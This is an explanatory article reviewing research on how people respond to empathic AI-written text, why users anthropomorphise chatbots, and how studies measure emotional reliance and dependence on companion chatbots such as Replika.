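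People's preference for human-written replies depended on what the reply expressed. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes a study in which researchers prompted a model to emphasise understanding, shared feeling or concern. People rated replies that emphasised understanding almost the same whether they were labelled as human or AI, but they rated replies that expressed shared feeling or concern higher when they thought a human had written them. This makes sense, because "I feel your pain" is true only if the writer feels something, while "You must be dreading Monday" can be correct whoever wrote it.

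The penalty for an AI label in such experiments is often modest. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde found that people rated medical advice as less empathic when it was labelled as AI-written. The difference was 0.27 standard deviations, which would move a typical rating from the 50th percentile to about the 39th. Advice labelled as written by a human and AI together was rated no better than advice labelled as written by AI alone.

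Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found little evidence of the penalty they expected for advice labelled as AI-written. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, they asked people to rate short pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible break-up. Half the pieces came from people and half from GPT-4. Each participant saw five, all with the same label regardless of their true source. The table shows results from the first experiment, in which 641 participants gave ratings from 1 to 5. The three columns of differences are calculated here from the averages for the human and AI labels, leaving out a third group that saw no label.

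| What participants rated | Effect of the words | Disclosure penalty | Gap when labels are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | +0.44 | 0.17 | +0.27 |
| Author detects the friend's feelings | +0.52 | 0.12 | +0.40 |
| Author shares the friend's feelings | −0.10 | 0.13 | −0.23 |
| Author wants to engage with the friend | +0.32 | 0.15 | +0.17 |

When the labels were true, GPT-4 scored higher than humans on every rating except sharing the friend's feelings. None of the penalties was statistically significant, and neither was the small advantage that human-written words had on shared feeling.

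One reason may be that many people barely noticed the label. The researchers excluded nearly a third of those who started because they could not correctly recall their instructions at the end. In a second experiment with 500 participants, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page and added an emoji. This time the AI label significantly lowered ratings of quality (by 0.31 points) and shared feeling (by 0.33). GPT-4's words still raised the quality rating by 0.59 points, almost twice as much as the label lowered it.

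The choice of texts may also have weakened the penalty. Festor and colleagues used the pieces that earlier readers had judged most human-sounding, and GPT-4 had been instructed to seem human. Participants were also judging advice meant for someone else. A person whose own relationship is ending might care much more about whether the writer really feels sympathy.

### When a friend sends a machine's words

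The largest penalties occur when one person passes off AI text as a personal message. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from Alex, who was either a close friend saying thank you, a colleague giving feedback, or an applicant for a job as a nanny or data analyst. ChatGPT wrote all the emails, and the researchers edited them lightly. Each participant received one of four kinds of information about who wrote the email, then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and thoughtfulness. In the table, 0 is the average across all participants.

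| What participants learned about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| It could be by Alex or by AI | 0.13 |
| AI generated all of it | −0.94 |

The difference between the human and AI conditions was 1.69 standard deviations, about six times the penalty for medical advice. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical rating of Alex as an AI user would fall around the 5th percentile of ratings of Alex as the real author. One participant said they would have been "upset and hurt that Alex didn't even take the time to thank me". Molnar said that handing personal communication to AI can feel like a betrayal. But the participants were imagining a friend, and someone with a real friend has years of other evidence that the friend cares or doesn't.

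Participants who learned nothing about the author rated Alex as highly as those who knew that Alex had written every word. They apparently did not consider AI at all. Those who knew that it was possible became a little more critical, and Zhu and Molnar used their ratings to estimate how strongly they suspected it. If an uncertain reader's impression is an average of the other two impressions, weighted by how likely each author seems, then

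implied suspicion = (0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.2

Readers therefore acted as if there were about a one in five chance that AI had written the email. They may have had stronger suspicions but given Alex the benefit of the doubt, since falsely accusing a friend seems worse than being a little naive. Meanwhile, 46% of the same participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

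Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, describes a second experiment, run seven months later with 654 new participants. The texts now included a dating profile and an apology for cancelling dinner, and the results were the same. Participants also estimated how much effort the sender had made and how well the text reflected the sender's feelings. Differences in these estimates statistically accounted for the whole penalty. Causation could run partly the other way, because people who dislike Alex may therefore judge that he made no effort.

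Using AI often did not make people more suspicious of others. In Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, Molnar adds that participants who used AI at least every other day penalised its disclosed use slightly less. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty both for messages people wrote with AI assistance and for wholly generated ones.

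### Poems, stories and jokes

Poems and stories are rarely about their readers, so they are a way to test whether AI text can move people without appealing to their circumstances. Porter and Machery (2024), whose work Zhu and Molnar cite, found that readers could not tell AI-generated poetry from human poetry and, when they did not know the author, rated the AI poetry more favourably.

Results for stories are less consistent. Festor and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2024) in which human-written stories scored higher on empathy than AI-generated ones, regardless of who readers thought had written them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found no significant difference in authenticity between human-written stories and ones that GPT-4 had adapted to the reader. A model can express sympathy with phrases it has encountered many times, but a story needs a particular person with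 particular troubles. GPT-4 may have done better in Bhattacharjee's experiment because each reader had supplied those troubles, though the two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

The label has a more predictable effect. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants and consistently found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped to write it. Perceived authenticity statistically accounted for at least part of the drop. The complaint against Alex was different, because he owed his friend some effort. A poet doesn't owe strangers that effort, but people reading a poem about a child's death may want to know that someone really lost a child.

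Ratings of a story may also fail to capture absorption, the state in which readers lose track of their surroundings and follow events as if they were present. Someone could be absorbed in a novel all night, learn in the morning that a model wrote it, and sincerely give it two stars. To find out whether being told that a model wrote a story reduces absorption, researchers would have to tell some people before they start and measure absorption while they read.

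Timing may matter even more for jokes, because people often laugh before they think about who wrote the line. Gentle humour could make a story more engaging in Quan's experiment, but a story can score higher on engagement without making anyone laugh, and none of the stories had an AI label.

### Does knowing the source protect people?

If people find a text less moving once they learn that AI wrote it, this disclosure penalty might seem to keep them fairly safe from the emotional pull of chatbots like ChatGPT, since users know from the start that they are talking to an AI.

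Many people are moved even when they know a machine wrote the reply. The man who had lost his father knew he was writing to a machine, and he opened up because of its reply. His account may be exceptional, but experiments with honest labels support the same conclusion. Labeling a reply as AI lowers its rating, but not necessarily below that of a human reply. In Yin's experiment, readers who knew they were reading AI text felt about as heard as readers who knew a person had replied to them. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that outside observers rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when the labels were accurate.

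The most direct test is the fourth study in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026). In it, 148 people described six situations from their own lives for which they would have liked empathy, and chose a human or an AI to respond to each. They then received replies to up to two of the situations from the sources they had chosen. Other online participants wrote the human replies, GPT-4o wrote the AI ones, and all were labeled truthfully. People chose a human 58% of the time, but on a seven-point scale they rated the AI replies 0.26 points higher both for empathy and for making them feel heard.

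People chose the source for each situation, which weakens this comparison. They might have saved their most painful problems for a human and then judged the replies more strictly. The AI's advantage also depends on the human replies it is compared with. In two earlier studies with imagined situations, where undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, the gap was more than 0.8 points. It shrank to about 0.2 when Wenger and colleagues used human replies selected for quality, some by crisis responders. The team did not test a reply from a friend or partner, whose sympathy may matter because of who they are.

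Participants also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some may have answered as if the AI were a person, since the question makes little sense otherwise. Alex's readers, by contrast, punished him for avoiding work that they expected of a friend. A chatbot's user has no such expectation, so the very large penalty in Zhu and Molnar's experiment is a poor guide to how she will react to a chatbot's sympathy.

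Knowing that a reply comes from an AI may still protect people by leading them to turn to humans instead. Across Wenger's four studies, participants chose a human between 57% and 62% of the time. In Rubin's research, many people preferred waiting for a human reply to getting an AI reply at once, and some waited just for a human to read what they had written, without replying. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, calls it a paradox that people prefer human empathy despite sometimes rating AI's more highly. Both findings can be true if people want more from empathy than well-chosen words, such as knowing that somebody has given them some time.

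But the preference is modest, and it helps only when a human is available. About a quarter of participants in Wenger's fourth study chose AI for most of their situations. A widow awake at three in the morning may have no one else to talk to, in which case even a reply she values much less because a machine wrote it can be a comfort. She would learn nothing new from mandatory reminders that a chatbot is not human. These experiments measured reactions to single replies, so they cannot show whether the penalty grows or fades over weeks of conversation.

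## Why do readers treat the system as someone?

Psychologists have two well-known explanations for why people respond to a chatbot as they would to a person, even when they know it is software. One is that people apply social habits to computers without thinking. The other is that people attribute human traits to a machine more readily in some circumstances, such as when they want company.

### Habit or the wish for company

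Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, developed the first explanation in the 1990s, when computers could barely hold a conversation. In an experiment by Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then answered questions about its performance. Some answered on the same computer, and others on an identical machine or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it higher, much as students are kinder about a lesson when the teacher asks them in person. A second experiment, with 30 people and talking computers, had the same result. Participants in such studies usually denied that they were being polite.

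In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 students to rank 12 items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, and then to discuss the items with a computer that ranked them differently. Students who expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer felt more like its teammates, moved their rankings closer to its own and found its information friendlier, although every student saw the same text. Merely calling the student and the computer the "blue team" had no such effect. A student who shares a grade with a computer has a sensible reason to take its ranking seriously, so some of this behaviour may not have been social, but that reason doesn't explain why the same text seemed friendlier.

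*Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992), the summary of an early talk, described such responses as anthropomorphism. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) rejected that description and argued that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", so a cue such as language triggers a familiar routine before they consider whether a computer deserves politeness. On this view, a person can be polite to a machine without attributing feelings to it.

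Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed the second explanation, which concerns the human qualities people attribute to a thing and why these vary. They named three influences. The first is how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply. Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me* explains that a voice or a pair of eyes can be enough to bring it to mind. The second is the wish to predict and understand, which *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a chapter by one of the same researchers, connects to a general desire for control. For example, a driver whose car starts only on some mornings may decide that it is moody. The third is the need for company.

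The two explanations lead to different expectations about a lonely user and an expert one.

| User | If social habit explains the response | If Epley's three influences explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely | Responds like anyone else who meets the same cues | Anthropomorphises more, because she wants company |
| Expert | Also responds socially, because habit doesn't depend on what she knows | Probably anthropomorphises less, because she has other ways to predict the system |

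Epley and colleagues explicitly predict more anthropomorphism when people lack social connection. The entry for the expert is an inference from their theory, and it could be wrong, because an engineer who badly wants to know what a chatbot will do next may find it convenient to think about what it "wants". Freire and colleagues observe that even experts slip into such language.

Nass's participants were experienced computer users, which suggests that familiarity with computers doesn't remove the response. But a student in 1996 could know a word processor well without understanding how a program produces its replies. Lilian Weng, who felt heard by ChatGPT while leading safety work at OpenAI, is a better example, though she is only one person.

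Other evidence suggests that it does matter whether people know they are dealing with a computer. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people directed more interpersonal displays, such as friendly expressions, at an interviewer they believed was human than at one they believed was a computer. The disclosure penalty also suggests that this knowledge matters, because telling people they were dealing with a computer would have little effect if they responded purely by habit.

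In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) gave 22 adults a companion chatbot called Day for a month, then showed them its hidden instructions and conversational goals. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted, as if they had seen a puppet's strings.

Both explanations can apply at different moments. Lombard and Xu (2021) treat mindless and mindful anthropomorphism as complementary. A man might thank a chatbot by reflex and, a minute later, think that it can't have minded helping him. *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) also combines the theories, using Epley's to explain why people see an AI system as human-like and Nass's to explain why they then respond to it socially.

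### Wording that suggests a person

Before chatbots, nearly all fluent and responsive language came from people. Freire and colleagues compare the impression of a mind behind chatbot text to seeing a face in a cloud, and call it "linguistic pareidolia". Some wording strengthens this impression. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of wording | Example |
|---|---|
| First-person feeling | "I was so relieved when you wrote back." |
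| Claimed experience | "I hated my first week at a new school too." |
| Empathy | "Losing him so suddenly must have been a terrible shock." |
| Memory of the user | "Did your sister's operation go well on Tuesday?" |

These sentences differ in how misleading they are. No chatbot has had a first week at school, so that claim is false whether or not machines can be conscious. The sentence about relief is true only if the system can feel relief. The remark about a terrible shock may be correct even if the chatbot feels nothing, and the question about the operation may rest on an accurate stored note. A developer could therefore remove every false claim about the chatbot and still leave much of the wording that makes it seem like someone.

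Yun and colleagues found that the chatbot Day also seemed more intentional when it kept asking participants for more detail about how an event had made them feel. Some participants felt pushed by these questions. When Day said it was bored and changed the subject, they thought it was deliberately taking over.

### Scoring the wording over a conversation

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces an automated test for wording of this kind. The test covers 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and attempts to build a relationship.

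The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" They had a language model adapt each one to eight scenarios involving friendship, life coaching, careers or everyday planning. This gave 960 openings. A language model then played the user and kept each conversation going until the chatbot had replied five times, so

replies per chatbot = 120 × 8 × 5 = 4,800

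Three language models judged whether each reply contained each of 13 behaviours. Each model answered three times, and its most common answer counted. The researchers recorded a behaviour as present if at least two of the three models found it. They measured a fourteenth behaviour by counting words such as "I" and "me". A behaviour's score is the percentage of the 4,800 replies that contain it.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested four systems from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large) and found similar profiles of human-like behaviour. Only two behaviours, validating the user's feelings and using the first person, appeared in more than half of every system's replies. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. Developers have since replaced these models, so the study's method is now more useful than its scores.

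For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first reply. A single-question test would miss those later appearances. This doesn't establish that chatbots grow more human-like as a conversation continues. If a rare behaviour were equally likely in each of five replies, about 80% of its first appearances would come after the first reply, because four of the five replies do.

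The researchers also found that a reply was more likely to show human-like behaviour if it followed another reply that did. One claim might lead to the next, as when a chatbot mentions its childhood and the user then asks about its parents. But the topic could also produce this pattern, since a conversation about friendship invites such remarks throughout.

To test whether the behaviours affect real people, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,101 adults to chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. On average, people rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. The reported test statistic implies that if we picked one user of each version at random, the user of the first would have given the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. When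 describing the chatbot in their own words, users of the first version also tended to use language better suited to a person.

The random assignment shows that the instructions caused the difference in ratings, but it is less clear what the ratings mean. Someone who calls a chatbot human-like may believe it has a mind, or may be accurately describing how it talks, for example about its childhood.

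### Adolescents and their parents

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) studied how this wording appeals to young people. The participants were 284 pairs in the United States, each an adolescent aged 11 to 15 and a parent. Everyone read two short chats in random order. In both, a student was upset because classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encouraged the student to speak to the classmates.

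One chatbot had a relational style and made promises such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other had a transparent style and referred to itself in the third person, as in "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting". Adolescents then chose the chatbot they preferred for themselves, and parents chose one for their child. The table leaves out people who were unsure or wanted neither, including 27 adolescents who rejected both.

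| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

Parents were about twice as likely as adolescents to choose the transparent chatbot, but more than half of parents preferred the relational one. Adolescents rated the relational chatbot 0.73 points higher than the transparent one for human-likeness on a five-point scale and 0.79 points higher for emotional closeness. They also liked and trusted it more.

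The adolescents may well have found the transparent chatbot less helpful than the relational one, although Kim and colleagues conclude that they found both similarly helpful. That conclusion is shaky because it rests only on the difference not being statistically significant. The relational chatbot scored 0.41 points higher for helpfulness, a larger gap than the 0.31 points for trust, which was significant in a model with different adjustments.

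According to their parents, adolescents who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships than those who chose the transparent style or liked both, and poorer friendships than those who liked both. These adolescents also reported more stress and anxiety than those who chose the transparent style. The groups did not differ significantly in depressive symptoms, and differences in social isolation were too weak to separate any two groups reliably.

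Kim and colleagues describe the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents, but the typical adolescent who preferred it was not in serious trouble. The questionnaires are scored so that a reference population averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Adolescents who preferred the relational style scored 51.3 on anxiety, close to that average, while those who preferred the transparent style scored 44.9. The gap exists mainly because the group that preferred the transparent style, only about 35 adolescents, was unusually calm. The relational group's family relationship score of 46.6 is better evidence of difficulty, though only mild difficulty.

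The two chatbots differed in style as well as in honesty about feelings. The transparent one avoided the first person, cited research and talked about "many students", so it sounded rather stiff. A reply such as "I'm a program and can't feel hurt, but being ignored like that is horrible" would be both warm and honest. Comparing replies like this with the relational chatbot's would show whether adolescents like claimed feelings or just dislike stiff prose. The participants also only read other people's chats, so their choices show which chatbot they preferred, but not who would come to rely on either one.

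### Three weeks with Replika

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 completed the trial, 78 in the chatbot group and 77 in the games group.

The chatbot and game groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (such as satisfaction with friendships), or how they thought their daily task had affected their relationships. A trial of this size could easily miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so small benefits or harms remain possible. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, by just under half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant on day 21. Four weeks after the trial,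 22% of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey had continued chatting, while 62% of the players had continued with the games.

Among the chatbot users in Guingrich and Graziano's study, those who wanted more company on day 1 anthropomorphised Replika more over the following weeks (a correlation of 0.40). Those who anthropomorphised it more also reported a larger influence on their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52). They mostly considered this influence helpful.

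The researchers combined these links in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship between two things passes through a third. Here the estimate was

path through anthropomorphism = link from wanting company to anthropomorphism × link from anthropomorphism to reported influence = 0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

The total association between wanting company and reported influence was 0.29, and anthropomorphism accounted for a little over half of it. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that anthropomorphism is a key mechanism by which chatbots affect people's social lives.

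The mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups, because it compares people within the chatbot group who already differed in many ways. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use Replika or play Wordle, but they didn't assign how much people wanted company or how human-like they found Replika. Someone enthusiastic about AI might both anthropomorphise Replika and credit it with improving her friendships, even if neither caused the other. Positive attitudes to AI did predict anthropomorphism in this study. The order could also be reversed, since users who feel that the chatbot has helped them may then start to see it as a kind of person.

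People who anthropomorphised word games more also reported that the games had more influence on their relationships, with a correlation of 0.33. It seems unlikely that seeing a mind in a word game affected people's relationships. More likely, some people give higher answers to all such questions. This tendency may also contribute to the link for Replika, but that link was stronger, so the tendency may not explain all of it.

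The outcome measured in the mediation analysis was how people believed the chatbot had affected their relationships. Their scores on the separate social health questionnaire were not significantly linked to anthropomorphism. A stronger test would be to randomly assign people to a more or a less human-like version of the same chatbot, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and then follow their friendships for several months.

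Loneliness had almost no correlation with anthropomorphism (0.03), which is the most interesting result for the theories. Being lonely is different from wanting company at a given moment, since some lonely people have given up on company and some sociable people want it constantly. Guingrich and Graziano cite earlier experiments that made people feel lonely, for instance by telling them they would probably end up alone, and found more anthropomorphism. They suggest that these experiments may instead have prompted a wish to connect. Their explanation fits Epley's theory if the need for company means an active wish and not a general lack of friends.

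### A survey of companion users

*When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 666 adults in China who used companion apps or similar chatbots. The participants came from user communities on Weibo and RedNote. They rated how human-like their companion seemed and how well talking to it satisfied their psychological needs to feel free, connected and capable. They also answered six questions about dependence, such as whether they had tried and failed to cut down or felt anxious when the companion was unavailable.

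Perceived humanness correlated with need satisfaction (r = 0.57) and dependence (r = 0.56), and need satisfaction correlated with dependence (r = 0.53). In a mediation analysis, need satisfaction accounted for about a third of the link between humanness and dependence. One interpretation is that a companion that seems human satisfies more needs and is therefore harder to give up.

Liu and colleagues warn that their survey can't establish this, because they asked every question at one point in time. Dependence might have come first and led people to see their companion as more human. They add that all the answers were self-reports from a single questionnaire, and that questions with similar meanings may have inflated the correlations. For example, one humanness item is about whether the companion understands the subtle meanings in what the user says, and one dependence item is about whether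 it really understands the user as a person. Someone who agrees with the first will probably agree with the second, whether or not they are dependent.

Lonelier users saw their companions as only slightly more human-like, with a correlation of 0.19. The correlation in Guingrich and Graziano's trial was 0.03, but its 78 chatbot users were too few to rule out a correlation of 0.19. The two studies are therefore compatible with a weak tendency for lonely people to anthropomorphise more. In the full sample, need satisfaction was also more strongly linked to dependence among lonelier users. This difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant among the 583 people who mainly used one of the five named companion apps, so it may not apply to companion apps in general.

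### How many people think AI is conscious?

Yun and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, or able to feel. The median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. The survey predates all four models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, and the share may have changed considerably since.

The question was also about "some AI systems", so a person could answer yes with a robot or a secret laboratory project in mind and still regard the chatbot on her phone as a clever program. Everyday remarks are even harder to interpret. One participant in Yun's study said of Day, "It has a mind of its own", but people also say that about objects they don't believe have minds. Beliefs about AI consciousness can also change, as they did in an experiment in which people spent a month with relationship-seeking AI, the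 kind that invites a bond by claiming feelings or showing personal interest.

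## How is emotional reliance measured, and how common is it?

Published estimates of how many people rely emotionally on chatbots range from about one user in 700 to one adult in three. Much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers count. Some survey people, others read chats or forum posts, and companies use software to analyze the messages on their own servers. Someone who asks a chatbot for comfort once a year would appear in some counts but not others.

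### Turning a bond into a score

*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* shows how psychologists build a questionnaire. The researchers interviewed 52 Chinese adults who confided in a chatbot or saw it as a friend or partner, and used the interviews to write 51 statements. They dropped two after experts reviewed the wording, then asked 673 chatbot users to rate the other 49 from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

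They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements people tend to answer alike. This step included only the 474 participants who regarded AI as a confidant, friend, partner or relative. They kept 20 statements in four groups of five.

| Part of the scale | Two of its statements, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Emotional realism | The AI's concern for me is real. The feeling between us goes both ways. |
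| Separation anxiety | It would break my heart if an update left the AI unable to recognise me. I get frightened when it seems about to leave me. |
| Emotional investment | I tell the AI about it when I'm upset. I try to soothe the AI when it seems upset. |
| Romantic intimacy | I like being intimate with the AI. I imagine its characters turning up in my real life. |

A person's score is the average of the 20 answers. People who called AI a tool or assistant averaged 2.23, those who called it a confidant or emotional outlet averaged 3.59, and those who called it a friend, partner or family member averaged 4.17. A working scale should produce this order, but this test is easy to pass, because someone who has just described an AI as her partner is unlikely to deny that she enjoys being intimate with it.

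The total can also miss plain reliance. Suppose a man tells his chatbot about every worry, every success and most of his day, but regards it as software and would not miss it. He fully agrees with the three statements about sharing and fully disagrees with the other 17:

score = (3 × 5 + 17 × 1) ÷ 20 = 1.6

He scores well below the average for people who call AI a tool, although he turns to it for comfort all the time. The scores on the four parts are more informative than the total for this purpose. The researchers also dropped a statement describing oneself as deeply emotionally dependent but kept one about the fear of losing the connection.

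People answered the 20 statements very consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of this consistency) of 0.905 out of a maximum of 1. The researchers had removed every statement worded in the opposite direction, such as one that AI will never have a consciousness of its own, because those statements formed a separate group. Agreeing with any remaining statement therefore raises the score, so someone who tends to agree with whatever a questionnaire suggests will seem strongly bonded. This tendency may also partly explain the high alpha.

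Scores correlated at 0.44 with the share of a person's conversations that were emotional, but at only 0.27 with daily time spent chatting, so hours of use are a poor substitute for asking people about their reliance. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes the similar point that people who use a chatbot for the same amount of time can do so for casual enjoyment, for some extra reassurance, or as a central way of managing distress.

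A high score doesn't imply harm either. The researchers intended the scale to be neutral about whether a bond is good for the person who has it. Higher scores did correlate (0.53) with stronger agreement that talking to the AI gives life meaning or makes the future look brighter. This is weak evidence of benefit, since each statement credits the AI and an enthusiast would agree with all of them.

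Other scales with similar names measure different things. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed across five studies with 1,259 people. It measures emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and "normative regard", meaning respect or moral consideration for the AI. Someone who thinks people should be polite to machines could score higher on the third part without feeling close to any machine.

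*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that researchers often adapt scales of "AI dependence" from scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction. Questions about craving and withdrawal can then mix emotional dependence with functional dependence. A programmer with a deadline and a widower who talks to ChatGPT every night may both feel anxious when the service goes down, and they would get the same score on a question about anxiety.

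### The dispute over "attachment" and "addiction"

Several psychologists think their colleagues use clinical words too freely. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review by the clinical psychologist Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They compared the findings of 12 original studies of social robots and chatbots with strict definitions. Attachment had to meet all four of Bowlby's conditions, including a secure base from which to explore the world, and problematic use had to show signs such as loss of control.

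The 12 studies showed that people form bonds with chatbots that matter to them, but did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In one of them, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is consistent with attachment, but students would also report it if the chatbot were simply good company.

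The review has weaknesses too. The team lost the detailed logs of its original database search, so nobody can check which studies it passed over. In a second phase, the researchers verified each source against published records, removed a dissertation and a technical healthcare survey, and added a study they had overlooked. They describe the resulting set as non-exhaustive. Two of the 12 studies had not been peer reviewed, and the set mixes physical robots with chatbots, though the team sorted them by type. Researchers who never asked about a secure base could not show that users had one, so the review mostly reveals a gap in the questions researchers had asked. It doesn't establish whether users would have met the definition if they had been asked about every part of it.

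Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) found similar confusion in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review with a better-documented search. They started with 1,664 records and kept 37 studies of problematic AI use. One study from 2025 treats AI dependency as a form of behavioural addiction, while another from the same year describes dependence as generally less severe than addiction. A third was meant to study reliance but actually studied emotional bonding. Dagnino and colleagues therefore sorted the findings by what each questionnaire actually covered, into compulsive use, cognitive reliance (such as letting a chatbot do one's thinking) and emotional dependence. They did not grade the quality of the studies, nearly all of which were surveys. More than half of the studies covered college or university students.

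Researchers who speak of attachment have a reasonable case. A research summary from Harvard describes a study in which Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. People also form attachments to pets, celebrities and objects, and a chatbot replies at any hour with little risk of rejection.

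*Human-AI attachment* (2026) applies the word "attachment" to a bond that is "one-way" and "non-reciprocal". That seems legitimate, because Bowlby's conditions concern the feelings and behaviour of the person who is attached. A toddler, for example, can be attached to a neglectful parent. The secure base condition is harder to meet. None of the 20 statements about affective bonding concerns it, although a scale that Hu and colleagues published in 2025 covers all four conditions. Even on that scale, agreeing that a chatbot gives one courage is weaker evidence of a secure base than being braver.

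The evidence for chatbot addiction comes largely from people who describe themselves as addicted. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish escapist role-play, "pseudosocial" companionship, and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which a person cannot stop asking questions. According to UBC Science's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the team examined 334 Reddit posts whose writers said they were addicted or feared they were, and compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse.

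Posts chosen in this way can show that some people have experiences resembling addiction, but not how often that happens. People who already think of themselves as addicts may also describe their habits in the language of addiction. Only one of the three types is mainly about emotional attachment, so even an accurate count of chatbot addicts wouldn't measure how many users are emotionally dependent.

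*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* suggests that chatbots could be addictive because they share features with activities already known to be addictive. They are always available, respond quickly and personally, and carry little social risk. But constant availability isn't enough to make something addictive, since dictionary apps have it too, and showing that chatbots could cause addiction does not show that they have. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, concludes that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companion AI as a clinical disorder.

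Dagnino and colleagues note an unresolved debate over whether problematic AI use is something new or another form of problematic technology use, like compulsive scrolling. A student who fails a course because he can't stop chatting with a chatbot needs help either way. The wording matters more in headlines and prevalence figures, where people described as "attached" or "addicted" may only have scored high on questions about liking a chatbot.

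### Dependence from the inside

Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, analysed 582 posts related to mental health from a Reddit community for Replika users, written between 2017 and 2021. They found emotional dependence that resembled dependence in human relationships and contributed to harm. Some users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions, which they had to look after. The researchers call this role-taking and think it distinguishes dependence on Replika from other kinds of technology dependence.

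The 52 people interviewed for the affective bonding scale gave similar accounts of more recent chatbots. Thirteen described social emotions towards the AI. Five mentioned guilt at neglecting it or anger during disagreements, and four talked about responding to its moods or comforting it. One said that if the chatbot got angry, "I'd think about how to comfort him." These counts are not rates, even for this small group, because the interviewers had no standard question about guilt and others may have felt it without mentioning it.

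A scale adapted from one for smartphone addiction would probably miss this experience. Its questions might cover craving the chatbot or failing to cut down, but someone can keep opening an app out of duty, with little craving or pleasure. The scale built from the interviews does include two statements about soothing the AI, which the researchers group with statements about confiding in it.

The posts came from people who chose to write about Replika and mental health, so they describe a kind of dependence but don't show how many users have it. Transcripts show more directly what happens in a conversation. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in companion chats far more often than observable harm. They separated how a person relies on the chatbot, for example by returning repeatedly for the same reassurance, from the adverse consequences. Those consequences can affect the individual,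 a particular relationship such as a marriage, or the person's wider social life.

Observable harm appeared in only 12 of the 114 conversations, and no single behaviour reliably went with it. The researchers thought the meaning of a behaviour depended on what accompanied it, such as distress, deference to the chatbot's judgement or a lack of other support. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may be collecting opinions, but the same question is more worrying if she has stopped asking anyone else and no longer trusts her own view.

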